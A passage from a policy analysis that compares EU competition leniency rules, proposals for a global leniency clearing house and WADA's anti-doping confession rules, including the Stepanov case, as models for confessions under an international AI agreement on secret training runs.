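The legislators kept the separate queues but made summary applications more reliable. Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2019) obliges member states to write the following procedure into national law:

1. **Applying to the Commission.** The firm must have asked the Commission for leniency, with either a marker or a full application, for a secret cartel affecting more than three member states. The article refers to leniency in general, so a firm that is second at the Commission appears to qualify as well.
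2. **Filing the summary.** The firm gives each national authority a short description of six matters: its own name and address, the other participants, the products and territories, the duration and nature of the conduct, the countries where the evidence probably is, and any other leniency applications it has made or may make.
3. **Checking the queue.** The authority checks whether another firm has already applied over the same cartel. If none has, and the summary is complete, the authority must tell the applicant so.
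4. **Waiting for the Commission.** Until the Commission makes clear whether it will pursue the case, it is the applicant's main contact. The national authority may ask only for specific clarifications of the six matters.
5. **Filing in full.** Once the Commission says that it will not pursue all or part of the case, the applicant must have the chance to submit a full application, within a reasonable period that the national authority sets. The authority may demand one sooner only in exceptional circumstances, when it is strictly necessary to define the case or decide who should handle it. The applicant may also volunteer one earlier.
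6. **Keeping the earlier date.** A full application that arrives on time counts from the date of the summary, provided that the summary covered the same products, territories and duration as the application to the Commission, including any updates to it.

The last step resembles perfecting a marker, but it preserves only the date of the national filing, not the date of the application to the Commission. DHL waited 37 days between its two applications, and under the directive a rival that filed in Italy during that time would still rank ahead of it there. The EU procedure therefore protects an applicant less than a marker that carried the Commission date into the national queue.

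The directive also creates a limited version of the link the Court had rejected. A national authority must now compare the summary with the Commission application before deciding whether the earlier date stands. This protects a firm if its filings match but can count against it if they don't. If the condition is read literally, a firm could even lose its earlier date for the products the summary named, though a court might well keep the date where the two filings overlap.

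The preamble makes the applicant responsible for keeping the two filings aligned. If the scope of the Commission application changes, the applicant must inform the national authorities and update its summaries. National authorities should be able to check for a mismatch through the network, but the preamble does not require them to. Neither the article nor the preamble makes clear whether an update keeps the original date if a rival has filed in between.

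The threshold of more than three countries would also need rethinking for AI. If the AI rule copied the EU's, a developer whose secret training run broke the laws of three countries would have no right to file summary applications.

### What national authorities still decide

A summary application protects the applicant's place in the queue, but the national authority still decides whether to grant leniency. It judges whether the evidence is good enough, whether the firm has cooperated fully and whether it coerced others to join or remain in the cartel, since coercion rules out immunity. It also judges whether the summary and the Commission application cover the same conduct. The directive sets no percentages for reductions, so the second applicant can receive a larger reduction in one country than in another.

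National authorities may also refuse a marker. Article 21 requires member states to allow markers for immunity applicants, but each authority must be free to grant or refuse a request and to set the deadline case by case. Member states may choose whether to offer markers to firms seeking only a reduction. A firm with a complete summary is therefore better protected than one that needs time to assemble its evidence and has not applied to the Commission.

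The Commission's timing adds to the uncertainty. Under the preamble, which sets no deadline, the Commission should decide within a reasonable period whether to pursue a case. In DHL's case, it took a year from the application to decide to keep only air freight. If an AI body took as long to choose its cases, developers would hold places in several national queues without knowing which ones would matter.

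National legislatures were slow to adopt even these rules. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2024), twenty-two member states missed the February 2021 deadline, and Estonia had still not adopted the directive by December 2023. The same report found that every member state had a leniency programme and that the core provisions broadly matched the directive. In a few countries, however, authorities could still ask for further information after a summary application, or demand a full application early without showing exceptional circumstances. The parties to an AI agreement would probably start with less in common than the member states, which already shared a court and a body of competition law.

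Protection for employees is also uneven. The directive requires member states to protect immunity applicants' staff from individual sanctions under certain conditions, but allows some flexibility over criminal penalties. A few countries provided no such protection or required each employee to apply separately, and one gave its public prosecutor wide discretion over whether to charge them. A manager who would have to testify in several countries might therefore resist a confession that was clearly in the company's interest.

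The directive deals more neatly with a firm that must report its conduct to another regulator. An applicant may not reveal its plan to seek leniency, except to other competition authorities. Under the preamble, the firm may still report the underlying conduct to another public body when the law requires it, as long as the report doesn't mention the leniency application. A developer in New York or Illinois could need a similar exception, because the 72-hour deadline for incident reports may expire while its lawyers are still preparing a confession.

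The same directive requires national authorities to be independent of their governments, which matters more for a state-directed breach than anything in Article 22. Their staff may not take instructions from ministers, and governments may not dismiss decision-makers for doing their jobs properly. According to the European Commission, several countries removed ministerial controls to comply, but a few still allowed government officials to take part in the authorities' proceedings. That is worrying enough in a cartel case, but if a government had ordered a secret training run, it could have one of its own officials take part in the regulator's discussion of the confession.

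### Removing the case from national authorities

Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003 provides another way to avoid conflicting decisions. When the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities lose their power to apply Article 101 to the case. If one of them is already working on it, the Commission must consult that authority first but doesn't need its consent. Nobody then has to reconcile the two queues, because only the Commission's can lead to a decision under Article 101.

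The protection begins when the Commission opens proceedings, which can be long after a firm confesses, and it covers only what is in the case the Commission takes. When the Commission left road freight to the national authorities, Italy could act on it and rely on its own queue. A firm that confesses to the Commission can't make it open a case, so the firm still has to file summaries in case the Commission declines.

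An AI agreement could give its central body a similar power. If the body opened a case over a secret training run, regulators in the countries involved would have to stop their own proceedings over the same breach. This would be especially useful if a government were accused of directing the breach, because its regulator could not then punish the company that confessed. But it would also stop an independent regulator in another country from acting, which would be a serious loss if the central body were slow or deadlocked.

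The arrangement works in the EU because the Commission can fine companies itself, a power that the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would lack. If such a body could take cases away from national regulators, a guilty developer would have nothing to fear from either level and so no reason to confess. Governments would have to give the central body power to penalise companies before they could safely let it take over cases. They might find that power harder to accept than a shared date.

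### DHL's dates under each rule

The same filings produce different winners under different rules. The table assumes that DHL's application to the Commission covered more than three member states and that every full application arrived on time.

| Rule | What decides rank in Italy | First for road freight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queues, as Italy applied them | The wording of each Italian filing | Schenker, 12 December 2007 |
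| Article 22, if DHL's July summary covered road freight | The date of DHL's summary | DHL, 12 July 2007 |
| Article 22, if the July summary covered only air and sea | Whether an update keeps the July date | Uncertain, probably Schenker |
| Article 11(6), if the Commission had opened a case on all freight | Nothing, since only the Commission's queue matters | DHL, at the Commission |
| Article 11(6), with the Commission pursuing only air freight | The Italian filings, as before | Schenker |
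| A date-carrying marker from the Commission | The Commission's date, if the marker covers road freight | DHL, 5 June 2007 |

Article 22 would have helped DHL only if DHL had won the argument about scope. On the Italian authority's reading, the July summary covered fewer products than the Commission application, so the full application would not have kept the July date. A quick update might not have helped either. DHL gave the Commission its information about Italian road freight on 20 December 2007. An update to its Italian filing that same day would still have been eight days behind Schenker, so DHL's place would have depended on whether the update counted from July.

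Under the directive, the Italian authority would at least have had to tell DHL earlier, in the summer of 2007, whether it was first. But the directive doesn't require that confirmation to list the products covered, so DHL and the authority could have continued to read the application differently until Schenker applied. An AI body could avoid this by requiring each regulator to confirm in writing the sites, period and type of breach for which it had recorded the developer as first. The developer could then correct a misunderstanding before a rival filed.

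A date-carrying marker would have put DHL ahead of Schenker, but Italy could still have refused immunity if DHL failed another condition. Italy could not have refused under a perfected binding marker. Either kind of marker would have needed a rule on whether DHL's June application covered conduct it discovered in December.

DHL did not clearly deserve priority over Schenker, which gave the Italian authority information on road freight in Italy before DHL gave any to the Commission. If DHL's broad early filing had secured first place everywhere, Schenker could have gained only a reduced fine by coming forward, and Italy might have learned about the road cartel later. A rule that lets a filing cover conduct the applicant hasn't yet found can reward a company for claiming as much as possible and investigating afterwards.

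However, a company can't know the full extent of a secret breach on the day of discovery. If every new detail sent it to the back of the queue, it would have a strong reason to delay reporting until its inquiry was complete. A reasonable compromise would let the original date cover later discoveries about the same project if the company reported them promptly, while unrelated breaches would get a new date. DHL would have had a reasonable case under this rule, but it would have struggled to explain why it told the Commission about Italian road freight in December and did not update its Italian filing until the following June.

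### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is revising the regulation that divides power between the two levels. Its consultation on the changes ran from July to October 2025 and received 82 submissions, 21 of them from national competition authorities, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to national governments. The consultation covered subjects such as interim measures, interviews, inspections of business records and cooperation within the network, but not leniency.

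Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, said in February 2026 that she wanted to address the risk of fragmented enforcement and that the analysis of options would continue until September, according to Bonini (2026) in *Competition*. The Commission planned to adopt a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* still gave that date after the Commission published its annual competition report in May. There was no sign of a published proposal by early December, so it is too early to say whether the final text will deal with leniency.

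The consultation gives little reason to expect a single queue. Its discussion of fragmentation concerned national competition laws stricter than the EU's, for which the national authorities wanted to keep the present system. Many welcomed closer coordination, but not if it made their work slower or less efficient. The authorities could raise similar objections if the Commission proposed making its own leniency dates binding on them.

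In *Competition policy* (2026), a resolution adopted on 7 July, the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess the merits of a dedicated European competition authority, including its effects on the network. A new authority would not merge the queues unless legislators also changed the leniency rules. Even the Commission's existing plan gave governments until 2027 or 2028 to adopt the revised regulation, so firms will probably have to keep filing separately for some time.

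## The proposal for one filing that reserves a place with many authorities

The EU's summary applications protect a firm only inside the EU. A member of a worldwide cartel also has to approach the authorities in the United States, Japan, Brazil and any other country that might punish it. John Taladay's *Time for a Global “One-Stop Shop” for Leniency Markers* proposes a system in which a single filing would reserve first place with all of them. Taladay, a competition lawyer in Washington, published the article in 2012, and BIAC submitted it to the OECD in December 2014 along with a paper of its own.

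### How the filing would work

Each authority would choose whether to join. Those that did would agree on the information an applicant must supply and on a minimum period for perfecting a marker. A confession would then go through these steps:

1. The applicant contacts a clearing house, which could be the US Department of Justice, the European Commission or both. It supplies roughly the information that the Commission already requires for a marker.
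2. The applicant selects the participating authorities from which it wants a marker.
3. The clearing house makes sure that the information is complete, then alerts the selected authorities and gives them an official date and time for the application.
4. Each authority holds first place for the applicant, unless somebody else has already reported the same conduct there. Taladay thought the initial period would have to be at least 30 to 45 days.
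5. The applicant perfects its marker separately with each authority, under that authority's own law, or withdraws it.

Only a first applicant could use the system, so it would not help a firm that wanted the same second or third place everywhere. Later applicants would still have to approach each authority separately, and most authorities would not reserve a place for them. According to the OECD, only 11 of the 43 jurisdictions with markers in 2014 clearly offered them to later applicants.

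### Twelve authorities out of twenty

In BIAC's example, twenty authorities have joined and the applicant selects twelve, perhaps because it doesn't operate on certain continents and could not have broken the law there. The clearing house alerts only those twelve. First place with the other eight stays open, so the applicant can approach them later, but another cartel member may claim it first.

Suppose that one of the twelve has already given a rival a marker for the same cartel. Under the proposal's conflict rule, that authority may refuse the new marker but can't void it anywhere else. The applicant is then first with eleven authorities and the rival with one. If the rival moves quickly, it can also take the eight open places, and the same cartel will have one immunity applicant in eleven countries and a different one in nine.

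The system would therefore make split queues less common without eliminating them. They would disappear if the first firm to file with any authority got first place with all of them, but an authority might then have to turn away a firm with good evidence in favour of one that had never contacted it. The conflict rule avoids that and prevents one early filing in a small country from blocking other firms' applications everywhere else.

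### The case for a single filing

Taladay and BIAC mainly wanted to prevent different cartel members from being the first to confess in different countries. Taladay thought that newer authorities suffered most when this happened. The first confession nearly always goes to the United States or the EU, so a newer authority may have to rely on a different cartel member. That member holds back because its admissions could hurt it in the larger jurisdictions, where it has more to lose.

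Many authorities may receive no confession. BIAC cited an informal poll of 150 experienced cartel lawyers, none of whom had worked on a case with more than ten leniency applications, although more than 50 jurisdictions enforced laws against cartels. BIAC assumed that many of the cartels in these cases had affected more than ten countries. That is plausible for global cartels, but the poll didn't measure it.

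A single filing could also reduce leaks. Before a local law firm can take on the applicant, it has to learn who the other cartel members are and check that it doesn't already represent one of them. Small countries often have few firms with an international reputation in competition law, and those firms may already work for other members, so the applicant may have to approach several. If the news reaches the rest of the cartel before the surprise inspections, the members could destroy evidence. With a clearing house, the applicant could reserve its places first and hire local lawyers afterwards.

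### What the authorities would give up

Taladay and BIAC maintained that participating authorities would give up no sovereignty. An authority could still refuse leniency, decide not to prosecute, or pursue a cartel it had discovered by other means. It would promise the applicant only the first opportunity to qualify for leniency. Taladay added that most authorities set their own marker procedures, so they could usually join without new legislation.

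This is mostly right, but even a promise of first place constrains an authority. Suppose a firm reserves first place in Canada through the clearing house, and the next day a rival brings the Canadian authority complete evidence. The authority can't give the rival immunity unless the first firm withdraws or fails to perfect its marker. Canada's own markers already constrain it in this way, but Canada decides how much information they require and how long they last. Under the proposal, it would have to agree on these terms with other countries. Japan and Sweden, which normally allowed two weeks in 2014, would have had to hold a place for at least twice as long.

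The proposal lets authorities with discretionary markers, such as the European Commission, refuse one if they find the information inadequate. This makes a single filing less valuable to the applicant, which can't be sure which places it holds until all of them have replied. BIAC conceded that the system would probably work best if markers were unconditional.

Taladay compared his system with the Patent Cooperation Treaty. An inventor who files one international application under it gets a filing date that more than 140 countries recognise, but each patent office still decides whether to grant a patent. This is very close to a date-carrying marker. Taladay mentioned a leniency system built on the same principle but did not develop it, because it would need some way to stop a firm from keeping its early date while it delayed giving each authority the evidence.

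### Objections in 2014

Competition officials discussed the idea at the OECD in December 2014, and the *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Markers* (2015) records their doubts. The EU delegation said that the authority receiving the application would have to check whether first place was still free in every affected country. This would take time and increase the risk of leaks, and it is already hard for a single authority to tell whether two firms are reporting the same cartel.

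The proposal partly answers this objection, because each authority would check its own queue after receiving the alert. But the authorities would still have to decide what counts as the same cartel. The Australian delegation described how an authority can get this wrong even within one country. If it treats one cartel as two, two members may receive immunity for the same conduct. If it treats two cartels as one, a firm with a separate cartel to report can no longer get immunity. When the Australian authority is in doubt, it prefers to say that no marker is available. Twelve authorities could easily reach different conclusions from the same alert, given that DHL and the Italian authority disagreed about a single filing.

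Canada's delegation pointed out that in countries where cartels are a crime, a prosecutor often decides on immunity. The competition authority could accept an alert from the clearing house without being able to commit the prosecutor. Criminal and administrative systems also set different thresholds for granting markers and leniency, and Canada questioned whether a shared system would make anything more efficient. BIAC acknowledged the difficulties and referred the delegates to its written paper. The paper answers the point about leniency thresholds by letting each country keep its own, but it doesn't explain how to secure a prosecutor's agreement.

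William Baer, who chaired the discussion, doubted that every affected country needed to take action to deter cartels. He also thought that authorities might struggle to avoid disrupting one another's investigations. BIAC replied that it didn't expect them all to act, but that some investigations would benefit if more authorities could collect evidence.

The OECD's background paper for the meeting had warned that an authority might refuse to join if it didn't trust other members to keep a confession secret or coordinate their searches. The paper noted that firms already risk leaks and uncoordinated searches when they approach authorities one by one, and suggested starting with a small group of authorities that trusted one another. That would be the safest way to begin, but it could exclude the newer authorities that were supposed to benefit most.

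The same paper found too little evidence to say that a shared system would produce confessions that authorities weren't already getting. In the proposal's favour, it roughly estimated that exposing one more cartel for every hundred could save tens of millions of dollars a year, because cartels do so much damage. Even a small effect would therefore be worth having, but the estimate isn't evidence that a shared system would expose more cartels.

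The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Discussion on the Use of Markers* (2015) called the idea "appealing and theoretically sound" but difficult to put into practice. It reported that the European Competition Network had considered a one-stop shop for its own members and rejected it. A worldwide system would have been harder still, because its members would have had less law in common.

### The renewed call in 2018

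Clifford Chance's *Highlights from ICN's annual cartel workshop 2015* (2015) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) proposed a one-stop shop at a 2015 workshop of the International Competition Network, a global network of competition authorities. The ICC promoted a proposal again in Singapore in 2016. But OECD (2018), a background paper, reported "almost no progress" towards agreements that would create such a system.

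For that meeting, BIAC renewed its request in its *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018), asking for a single "priority date" that would hold while the applicant secured and perfected markers under each country's rules. It proposed the same clearing house and conflict rule as in 2014.

The 2018 background paper added a stronger objection. A firm might know a lot about the cartel in some countries and nothing about it in others, yet hold first place in all of them. Another member that could expose the cartel in the remaining countries would then gain no immunity by doing so. The OECD concluded that each authority would need the power to ask for information about its own country and to withdraw the marker if the firm didn't provide it. This remedy is sensible, but every withdrawal could again leave the cartel with different first confessors in different countries.

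At the meeting, Brent Snyder, then head of Hong Kong's Competition Commission, called the one-stop shop useful but "not viable", especially for countries with criminal sanctions, which were unlikely to give up their discretion over prosecutions. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Challenges and Co-ordination* (2019) records that BIAC clarified that only the first applicant could seek priority, to determine whether a marker was available from the authorities it had chosen. If Snyder meant that foreign officials would decide whom to prosecute, his objection is too broad, because BIAC had left that decision to each country. But a prosecutor who honours a date set abroad loses some freedom to choose which cartel member to spare in return for evidence.

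A South American case shows why firms might worry about where their confessions end up. Colombia's competition authority gave one member of a soft-paper cartel full immunity. Ecuador's authority received leniency information and passed it to the General Secretariat of the Andean Community, a regional organisation with no leniency programme. The organisation then opened an investigation that included the firm with immunity in Colombia. In May 2018 BIAC cited media reports that the secretariat's staff had recommended the maximum fine for companies that had reported themselves. A clearing house would routinely pass confessions between authorities, so it would need strict limits on how those authorities could use them.

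### Why no worldwide system followed

The official position hardly changed. The International Competition Network's *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* (2020) states that an application to one authority never counts as an application to another. It advises authorities to coordinate voluntarily and lets each decide how much. Many authorities also can't reveal an applicant's identity to a foreign counterpart without the applicant's consent.

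The practical objections were serious, but the distribution of benefits probably mattered too. Taladay and BIAC accepted that the system could not work without the United States and the European Commission. These two already received most of the first confessions, so they had the least to gain, and they would probably have had to run the clearing house. Smaller authorities stood to hear about more cartels but could not set up the system by themselves.

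The business federation BusinessEurope's *EU Competition Policy Priorities for the Next Political Cycle* (2024) called for something narrower, a one-stop shop or "binding marker system" within the EU. The federation warned that a firm could lose first place when one authority transferred a case to another, or when several pursued it in parallel. It also wanted the network's model leniency programme to bind national authorities, and all of them to accept applications in English. BusinessEurope didn't specify whether a binding marker should guarantee immunity or only a place in the queue. A marker that kept its date across authorities would be enough to solve the problem it described.

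### If the state most likely to cheat stayed out

Voluntary membership is tolerable in cartel enforcement because firms can still apply separately to an authority that stays out. It would be a much greater weakness in an AI agreement if the state that stayed out were the one most likely to order a secret training run. A developer there could reserve first place with every participating regulator, which might protect its foreign subsidiaries. But its own regulator would not have to recognise the marker and could still punish the company and its staff.

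If the accused government stayed out of the system, the developer would benefit because the clearing house would not alert that government. Under Taladay's system, the developer could avoid the alert even if the government joined, since an applicant may leave any authority off its list. But the developer would then have no marker in the country where it probably faced the greatest danger, and its confession might also leak from one of the other regulators.

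Foreign chip suppliers and data-centre operators would have more to gain, provided that the countries able to punish them had joined. Their confessions could expose a state-directed breach from outside. But a clearing house for AI would need the countries with the most advanced developers, just as one for cartels would need the United States and the European Commission. Those countries would also be the most capable of breaking the agreement in secret, and each could avoid honouring markers by not joining.

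## Anti-doping: a central body that can bind national ones, and the Russian case

Vitaly Stepanov worked in the education department of RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency. In February 2010, during the Winter Olympics in Vancouver, he told the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) that RUSADA was helping to hide positive tests. He also said that coaches were doping many elite athletes, including his wife, the 800-metre runner Yuliya Stepanova, and that the state supported the doping.

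WADA writes the anti-doping rules and checks that sports federations and national agencies follow them. These organisations had already accepted a common set of rules, so WADA had the central position that Taladay's clearing house would have needed. Yet WADA did not investigate when Stepanov wrote to it. The Moscow Times reported in 2016 that he had exchanged hundreds of emails with WADA's staff, who finally advised him in 2014 to contact the Western media. A WADA spokesman confirmed the account and said the agency had no power to investigate until 2015.

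WADA also had nowhere safe to send the report, according to James Fitzgerald, its head of media relations. Its rules would have required it to pass the information to RUSADA, the international athletics federation or both, and both stood accused of protecting cheats. His explanation appears in *Ten years of trouble for a whistleblower couple on the run* (2024), an article from Play the Game, a Danish initiative on ethics in sport. The duty to share reports in Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement creates the same danger that a report will reach the bodies accused in it. But WADA's rules don't explain why four years passed before anyone suggested another route to Stepanov.

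Stepanova, unlike her husband, had broken the rules. She received a two-year ban in 2013 and decided to speak out because she felt the Russian sports authorities had betrayed her. WADA's chief investigative officer, Jack Robertson, told the couple that the agency couldn't help them and directed them to Hajo Seppelt, a German journalist. Stepanova secretly recorded conversations about doping with athletes, coaches, doctors and officials. The German broadcaster ARD aired the recordings in Seppelt's documentary in December 2014, days after the family fled Russia.

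WADA then set up an independent commission, led by its first president, Richard Pound. A wider investigation by Richard McLaren followed in 2016. McLaren concluded that Russia's sports ministry, its security service (the FSB) and the Moscow anti-doping laboratory had worked to protect doped athletes. Stepanov had reported much of this state-directed breach six years earlier.

The rules that gave WADA the power to investigate took effect in January 2015, only weeks after the documentary was broadcast, and had been in preparation for years. Play the Game's claim that the documentary led to the rule change is therefore doubtful. The documentary more plausibly explains why WADA used the power so quickly.

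### Cleared by one body and refused by another

By 2016 Stepanova had served her ban, but she still couldn't compete. The international athletics federation had suspended its Russian member, which shut almost all Russian track and field athletes out of international events. The federation let Stepanova run as a neutral athlete, as an exception, because she had helped expose the scheme.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC), which controls entry to the Olympics, refused to let her run in Rio de Janeiro that summer. It had excluded Russian athletes who had served doping bans. It also held against her that she had spoken out only after her own ban.

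No one had broken a promise, because the federation could readmit her only to the events it controlled. The federation considered her evidence valuable enough to justify an exception, while the IOC, with the same facts, asked whether her conduct made her a suitable Olympian. That is a reasonable question about character but a poor basis for a leniency policy, since the people with the best evidence have usually taken part in the wrongdoing and often speak only when they no longer benefit from silence. A developer that confessed to an illegal training run could face the same problem if an international body forgave it and a national regulator then refused it a licence because of its record.

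### The couple's life in exile

The family spent about two years in Germany before moving to North America in 2016. According to Spencer Harris, a professor of sport management and a friend of the couple, WADA's independent commission and its security consultant told them that Germany was unsafe and that WADA would take care of everything in the United States. Harris says they arrived on tourist visas and found they were on their own. They applied for asylum that year.

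In April 2024 the couple were still waiting for a decision on their asylum application, according to Play the Game. In 2018 the United States had begun processing the newest applications first, which moved theirs back in the queue, and Harris estimated that a decision could take another 10 to 15 years. This is a friend's account, and the couple declined to comment. WADA declined to discuss its support for them, citing the confidentiality it owes to sources.

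WADA can't grant asylum, but half of its governing members represent governments, and Harris argues that it could have asked them to speed up the application. The asylum clause in the draft AI agreements is a stronger commitment than any the Stepanovs had, but their long wait suggests that the clause also needs a deadline and a named country responsible for fulfilling it.

### What WADA can do with a report now

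The common rules that failed Stepanov have changed several times, and the latest version is WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026). According to Sport Integrity Australia, Australia's national anti-doping agency, WADA's board approved it on 5 December 2025, and it will replace the 2021 version on 1 January 2027.

WADA can now start its own investigations into athletes, national agencies and laboratories. Since 2017 it has run Speak Up, a secure online platform that receives about 150 tips a year. Someone in Stepanov's position could therefore report to a body with the power to investigate.

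The Code also deals with the danger of alerting the accused. A body that charges an athlete with doping must normally notify the athlete's national agency and international federation at the same time. With WADA's written approval, it may delay or withhold that notice. The Code's commentary gives the example of a highly confidential investigation that might implicate one of the organisations due to receive it. Under a separate change, national agencies will no longer have to reveal their confidential sources' identities when WADA investigates, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*.

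WADA still can't arrest anyone, search a building or seize a computer. It depends on insiders and on cooperation with the police and other public authorities, so it needs something to offer an insider who has also broken the rules.

### How a confession earns relief

Under Article 10.7.3 of the 2027 Code, a person who gives "substantial assistance" can have part of a ban suspended. The body handling the case, usually a national agency or an international federation, makes the decision. A typical case would proceed as follows:

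1. The athlete asks to talk "without prejudice", and the body must agree. If the talks produce no deal, the body can't use what the athlete said in them in anti-doping proceedings against the athlete, though it may use evidence from other sources.
2. The athlete discloses everything they know in a signed statement or recorded interview, and cooperates fully, which can include testifying.
3. The information leads an anti-doping body, a prosecutor or a disciplinary body to discover somebody else's violation or bring a case over it. Evidence that helps WADA uncover rule-breaking by a national agency or laboratory also counts.
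4. The body decides how much of the ban to suspend. It may begin with a small amount and increase it if the evidence turns out to be more valuable.
5. The body explains its decision to the organisations that have a right to appeal.
6. The athlete keeps cooperating. If the athlete stops, the body must reinstate the original penalty.

The third step will be easier to satisfy from 2027, when it will be enough for an authority to discover facts that amount to a violation. WADA explains that organisations with their own investigators had complained that assistance counted only if it led to criminal or disciplinary action. The change is valuable for anyone reporting a state-directed breach, because a government can often block a case even after investigators have learned the facts.

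The sixth step is riskier for the confessor than it looks. The information must remain "credible and valuable" throughout any later investigation. A government that controls the laboratory, the records and the other witnesses has many ways to make a truthful witness look unreliable. The athlete can appeal against reinstatement, but would have to defend old evidence from abroad.

The Code has several other forms of relief, with different requirements for the athlete. The table shows the most that each could take off a four-year ban.

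| What the person does | Largest relief | Time left to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a violation when there is no other reliable evidence of it | Half | 2 years |
| Accepts a charge and its penalty within 20 days | A quarter | 3 years |
| Gives other valuable information, such as how they avoided detection | 15% | About 3 years and 5 months |
| Gives substantial assistance, under a decision by the body handling the case | Three-quarters | 1 year |
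| Gives substantial assistance, under an exceptional agreement with WADA | The whole ban | None |

WADA can be much more generous than a national agency. In exceptional circumstances, it may agree to no ban, no publication of the case, and no repayment of prize money or costs. It may do this at any stage, even after a final appeal, and the athlete can ask WADA directly. Under these rules, a national agency could have reduced Stepanova's two-year ban to six months, but hers was RUSADA. WADA could have removed the ban without RUSADA's consent.

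An athlete can also combine some kinds of relief. If a runner admits doping before anyone suspects it and then exposes the coach who supplied the drugs, the admission could cut a four-year ban to two years, and the assistance could suspend three-quarters of the remainder, leaving six months to serve. According to WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a marked-up comparison of the two texts, the 2021 Code would have required the runner to serve at least a quarter of the original ban, or one year.

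### Relief for the best evidence

Anti-doping has no queue, so an athlete who reports later but has better evidence can receive more relief than the first to report. The commentary gives priority to a few kinds of information, including evidence about the doping of children and evidence of schemes that involve a public authority, a national agency or an accredited laboratory.

The 2027 Code takes this principle further. Under the 2021 text, the amount of relief depended partly on how serious the confessor's own violation was. The new text drops that factor and refers only to the value of the assistance, as WADA's comparison shows. A serious violation still means a longer initial ban, but it no longer reduces the relief a confessor can receive.

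Unlike American antitrust policy, Article 10.7.3 of the Code doesn't exclude people who led the wrongdoing, so it could help investigators reach the people who know most. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow laboratory, said that at least 15 Russian medallists at the 2014 Winter Olympics had taken part in a state-run scheme. He could hardly have claimed a minor role. Letting leaders qualify is harder to defend as justice, but only a handful of participants in a state programme may be able to prove where the orders came from.

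The drawback is that participants feel less pressure to hurry than cartel members do. A Russian coach in 2014 had no place in a queue to lose, and could wait to see whether the doping scheme survived. Waiting still carried some risk, because investigators might already know most of what a late witness could tell them.

The reward is also hard for a confessor to predict. The Code sets maximum amounts and directs decision-makers to value assistance in months or years, but it doesn't set a fixed reward for any particular kind of evidence. The European Commission's first leniency programme had the same weakness. An athlete can at least learn the likely terms in without-prejudice talks before giving anything away for good.

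For individuals inside a state-directed AI project, it may be better to base relief on the value of their evidence than on who reports first. An engineer deciding whether to accuse a government is likely to worry more about prison or exile than about a colleague getting there before them. A strict queue would also exclude a manager who came forward a week later with the written order. Companies, by contrast, have lawyers who can calculate what they would lose by coming second, so the race between them to confess is worth preserving. Value-based relief also works when only one company is involved, although that company would still need somebody else to expose.

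### Who must honour a deal, and who can challenge it

Under Article 15 of the Code, when a national agency, a federation, WADA or an appeal body suspends or lifts a penalty, the decision binds every organisation that has signed the Code. Neither the EU's network nor Taladay's proposal had such a rule. Signatories don't have to adopt or discuss the decision. It takes effect for each of them when they receive notice or when it enters WADA's shared database, whichever comes first.

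This resembles a binding marker, except that nothing reserves the confessor's place and that they don't know how much relief they will get until somebody has judged the value of their evidence.

Article 13 gives some of the same organisations a right of appeal. They appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Switzerland, although cases about lower-level athletes normally go to a national appeal body first. The table shows how this applies to an agreement between WADA and an international athlete.

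| Organisation | Must it honour the agreement? | Can it appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| The athlete's national anti-doping agency | Yes, after notice | Yes |
| The international federation for the athlete's sport | Yes, after notice | Yes |
| The International Olympic Committee | Yes, after notice | Yes, if the decision could affect the Olympics |
| The federation for another sport | Yes, after notice | No |
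| A government, prosecutor or criminal court | No | Not under the Code |

The national agency's right to appeal is a serious weakness when the state directs the breach. If a Russian athlete exposed RUSADA in return for relief, RUSADA could ask CAS to overturn the agreement. Organisations with a right of appeal can also request the complete case file within 15 days of receiving a decision, so an agency accused of helping the cheats could obtain the evidence against it, including the confession.

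The Code contains some protection against this. CAS normally reviews a case afresh and gives no weight to the judgment of the organisation that decided it. But when WADA has made or approved the deal, CAS may ask only whether WADA's decision was arbitrary, which an accused agency would find hard to prove. The relief also stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

The 2021 Code ruled out any appeal against WADA's own agreements on substantial assistance. The 2027 text deletes that sentence and lists decisions under Article 10.7.3 among those open to appeal, so it appears to allow a challenge. This could help an athlete if WADA had given them unreasonably little. But it would also let a hostile agency challenge an agreement, so an AI agreement would do better to let only the confessor appeal.

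The drafters could have kept the ban on appeals. Under Article 10.8, a person who admits a violation after an anti-doping body has confronted them can negotiate a penalty with that body and WADA. Nobody, including that person, can appeal against the terms. Someone who admits their own doping when challenged therefore gets a firmer settlement under the Code than someone who exposes a government.

### Confidential agreements

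WADA may authorise a confidentiality agreement that limits or delays disclosure of a deal, or of the kind of help the athlete is giving. The Code reserves this for "unique circumstances", and an investigation into the athlete's own national agency seems to qualify. The agreement would keep the accused agency from learning of the deal while investigators were still collecting evidence.

Secrecy weakens a deal, however, because the deal binds each organisation only once that organisation receives notice or the decision enters the shared database. An agency that doesn't know about the deal has no duty to honour it and might continue to pursue the athlete. The deadline for an appeal, normally 21 days, also starts only when an organisation receives the decision, and according to the commentary, the right to appeal can't expire before then. RUSADA could therefore still challenge an agreement that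 had been hidden from it for two years.

A sealed filing under an AI agreement would have the same problem, since a regulator can't honour a promise it has never seen. WADA can at least intervene, because it knows about the deal and can decide when disclosure is safe.

### What Article 15 would have done for Stepanova

If Stepanova had still been serving a ban in 2016 and WADA had lifted it under these rules, the IOC would have had to accept or appeal the decision, even if it judged her evidence differently.

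But her ban had ended, and she needed an exception from the exclusion of her country's athletes. Article 15 covers decisions to suspend or lift the penalties for an athlete's own violation. An exception from a collective exclusion doesn't clearly fall under it, so the IOC could argue that the athletics federation's decision still did not bind it.

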